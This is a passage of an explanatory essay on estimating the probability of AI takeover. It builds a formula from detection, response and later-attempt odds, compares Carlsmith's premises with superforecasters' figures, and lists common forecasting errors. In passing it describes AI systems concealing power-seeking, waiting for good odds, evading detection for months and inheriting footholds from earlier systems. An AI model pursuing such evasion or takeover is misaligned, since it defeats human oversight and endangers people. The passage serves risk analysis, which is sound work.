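One way to choose *q* is to start with its value if the odds stayed the same after each failure. If every later AI also had a 10% chance of succeeding before people caught it, and every recognised failure had a 50% chance of leading to an adequate response, *q* would be 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. Setting *q* at 30% therefore assumes that AI systems improve faster than the defences against them.

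The choice of *r* depends on which failures *d* includes, because weak attempts are easier to catch but scare fewer people. Aschenbrenner (2021), reviewing a report by Carlsmith in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, imagined people defeating a frightening attempt, halting work on such systems, and using narrower AI to solve alignment in the meantime. Carlsmith replied that there might be only a "narrow band" of ability in which an AI could scare the world into halting a profitable industry and still fail.

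Better detection may therefore help less than it seems. In the example with *r* at 50%, suppose better monitoring raised *d* from 45% to 70%, but the extra failures it caught were minor ones with only a 20% chance of prompting an adequate response. The average *r* would fall to about 39%, and the total would still be about 24%.

A forecaster also needs to decide how long a response has to last. Aschenbrenner expected people to have plenty of firepower from other AI systems. Carlsmith thought that without a way to build competitive aligned systems, defences were mostly a temporary fix, if they worked at all. If an estimate runs to 2050, *r* should be the chance that the response holds until then.

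### A sceptic's figures and a worried reader's

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the aim as understanding what drove their disagreement. A forecaster can do something similar on a small scale by filling in the formula twice.

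A sceptic of takeover might set *s* at 1%, because the models that finished the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack faced no active defenders, and the first AI to try may be overconfident. He might set *d* at 50%, since a takeover attempt would disturb far more than a few servers and Anthropic's newer monitors reliably caught its models' earlier misbehaviour. He might set *r* at 80% because OpenAI paused training and shelved a model over much milder problems. He might set *q* at 10% because defenders learn too, and he agrees with Aschenbrenner that competition keeps powerful agents in check, as it does with large companies and states. His total is about 4%.

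A worried reader might set *s* at 10%, because AI systems improved quickly at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and she expects a patient AI to wait until its odds are good. She might set *d* at 20%, because several of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months. Her *r* is 30%, because companies mostly closed the particular gaps behind the incidents and reached no binding agreement to slow down. Her *q* is 60%, because later systems will be stronger and may inherit notes or footholds from earlier ones. She also accepts Carlsmith's point that if nobody knows how to align advanced systems, the ones used for defence will probably be misaligned too. Her total is about 61%.

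The last two columns show what happens when one reader adopts the other's inputs:

| Input | Sceptic | Worried reader | Sceptic's total with the worried reader's value | Worried reader's total with the sceptic's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| *d* | 50% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| *r* | 80% | 30% | 9% | 41% |
| *q* | 10% | 60% | 14% | 38% |
| *s* and *d* together | | | 35% | 43% |
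| *r* and *q* together | | | 43% | 35% |

When the inputs are changed one at a time, the sceptic's total is most sensitive to *s* and the worried reader's to *q*. The effect of *r* depends on *q*, because a good response prevents more harm when later attempts are likely to succeed. Raising *r* by ten points lowers the sceptic's total by about one point and the worried reader's by four.

For both readers, changing *r* and *q* together moves the estimate more than changing *s* and *d* together. The no-practice argument is mainly about *s* and *d*, so even if it persuaded the worried reader to adopt the sceptic's view of the first AI completely, her estimate would fall only from 61% to 43%. The order would be different if the two readers disagreed more about *s* and less about *q*.

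Someone who finds both readers equally credible should average their totals, which gives about 33%, and not their inputs, which would give 27%.

Other sceptics doubt that an AI would try to seize power at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a strong enough version of it to support the fear that AI systems will disempower people. That is a reason to lower the chance of an attempt, which multiplies the whole formula, rather than *s*. If the chance of an attempt were 20%, the sceptic's 4% would become 0.8% and the worried reader's 61% would become 12%.

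### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind, from Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), has more steps. It gives the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.

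In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the same premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each figure is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
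| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

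Lack of practice would affect the estimates for the fourth and fifth premises, where the two columns also differ most on questions of fact. Carlsmith's figures for those two multiply to 26% and the superforecasters' to just over 1%, although the superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three. The gap doesn't show that lack of practice was the reason for the superforecasters' lower figures. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their estimates, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on long-range questions.

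The 26% is not directly comparable with the formula's total, because the fourth premise includes the chance that the systems seek power at all. Someone who shared Carlsmith's 2021 view should therefore expect a total above 26% once an AI is trying to seize power.

His figures already allow for part of the no-practice argument. He wrote that an AI might need trial and error to improve its abilities, some of it limited by the speed of real-world feedback, and he thought people might well contain a series of increasingly serious failures. He put only 65% on the fourth premise partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first. But he also suspected that an AI might learn to avoid getting caught at about the same time as it became able to see the benefits of power. In that case, the period of visible failures could be very short or absent.

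Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give too low an estimate if the forecaster judges each step in isolation. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies less than 2% overall. Once Trump had done the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Doing the first four was evidence that he could do the rest. Similarly, an AI that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would be more formidable than a forecaster might picture when considering the fifth premise alone.

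People also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave a 77% chance of catastrophe but thought this was a little low, probably because he had made the same mistake.

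Carlsmith knew about the problem and rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. He again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his figures consistent. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps. When he tried low and high values for all six premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40% in his draft, and from about 1% to 40% in the later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

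In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Even certainty that such systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised the product only to 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about something else too. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. That figure isn't limited to power-seeking or to the period before 2070, so it doesn't show how much his original estimate had changed.

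### Common mistakes

Several errors can produce a reasonable-looking number, but most leave a sign that a reviewer can check for:

- Some forecasters treat copies of a model as independent. The sign is a total that keeps climbing towards 100% as the number of copies grows. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same problem with lists of possible routes to a disaster. Someone who gives ten independent routes 5% each, when the right figure is 1%, will get a total of 40% instead of 10%.
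- Others count skill at the parts as skill at the whole. Their *s* goes up whenever a model sets a record on a benchmark, even if the benchmark involves no concealment and no opposition. The reverse error is also possible, since tests of separate skills hardly showed Claude Mythos Preview's lead on the 32-step attack.
- It is easy to apply the lack of practice twice. A forecaster lowers *s* because the AI has never rehearsed, then trims the final total because nothing like this has happened before. Writing a reason beside each number helps, because the same reason will appear in two places. Halving both the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's premises for lack of practice cuts his 5% to 1.3%, while halving one cuts it to 2.6%. Lowering the chance of an attempt as well can be legitimate, because an AI might hold back.
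- A low chance for the first attempt is not a low chance overall. An estimate that makes this mistake has no *r* or *q* in it. In the example with *r* at 50%, a single attempt has a 5% chance, the first AI has a 10% chance over its whole series of attempts, and the chance of an eventual takeover is 24%. All three are correct answers to different questions, so an estimate should state which one it answers.
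- An estimate may hold the AI's ability fixed over time. It will usually have no date, or it will give later AIs the same chance as the first. Both readers above avoid this, and even the sceptic's *q* is five times as high as his first AI's 2% chance of succeeding before people catch it. The opposite error is to let the AI improve while people's defences stay as they are. A forecaster can guard against both by naming the year and the kind of system she has in mind, and redoing the estimate when either changes.
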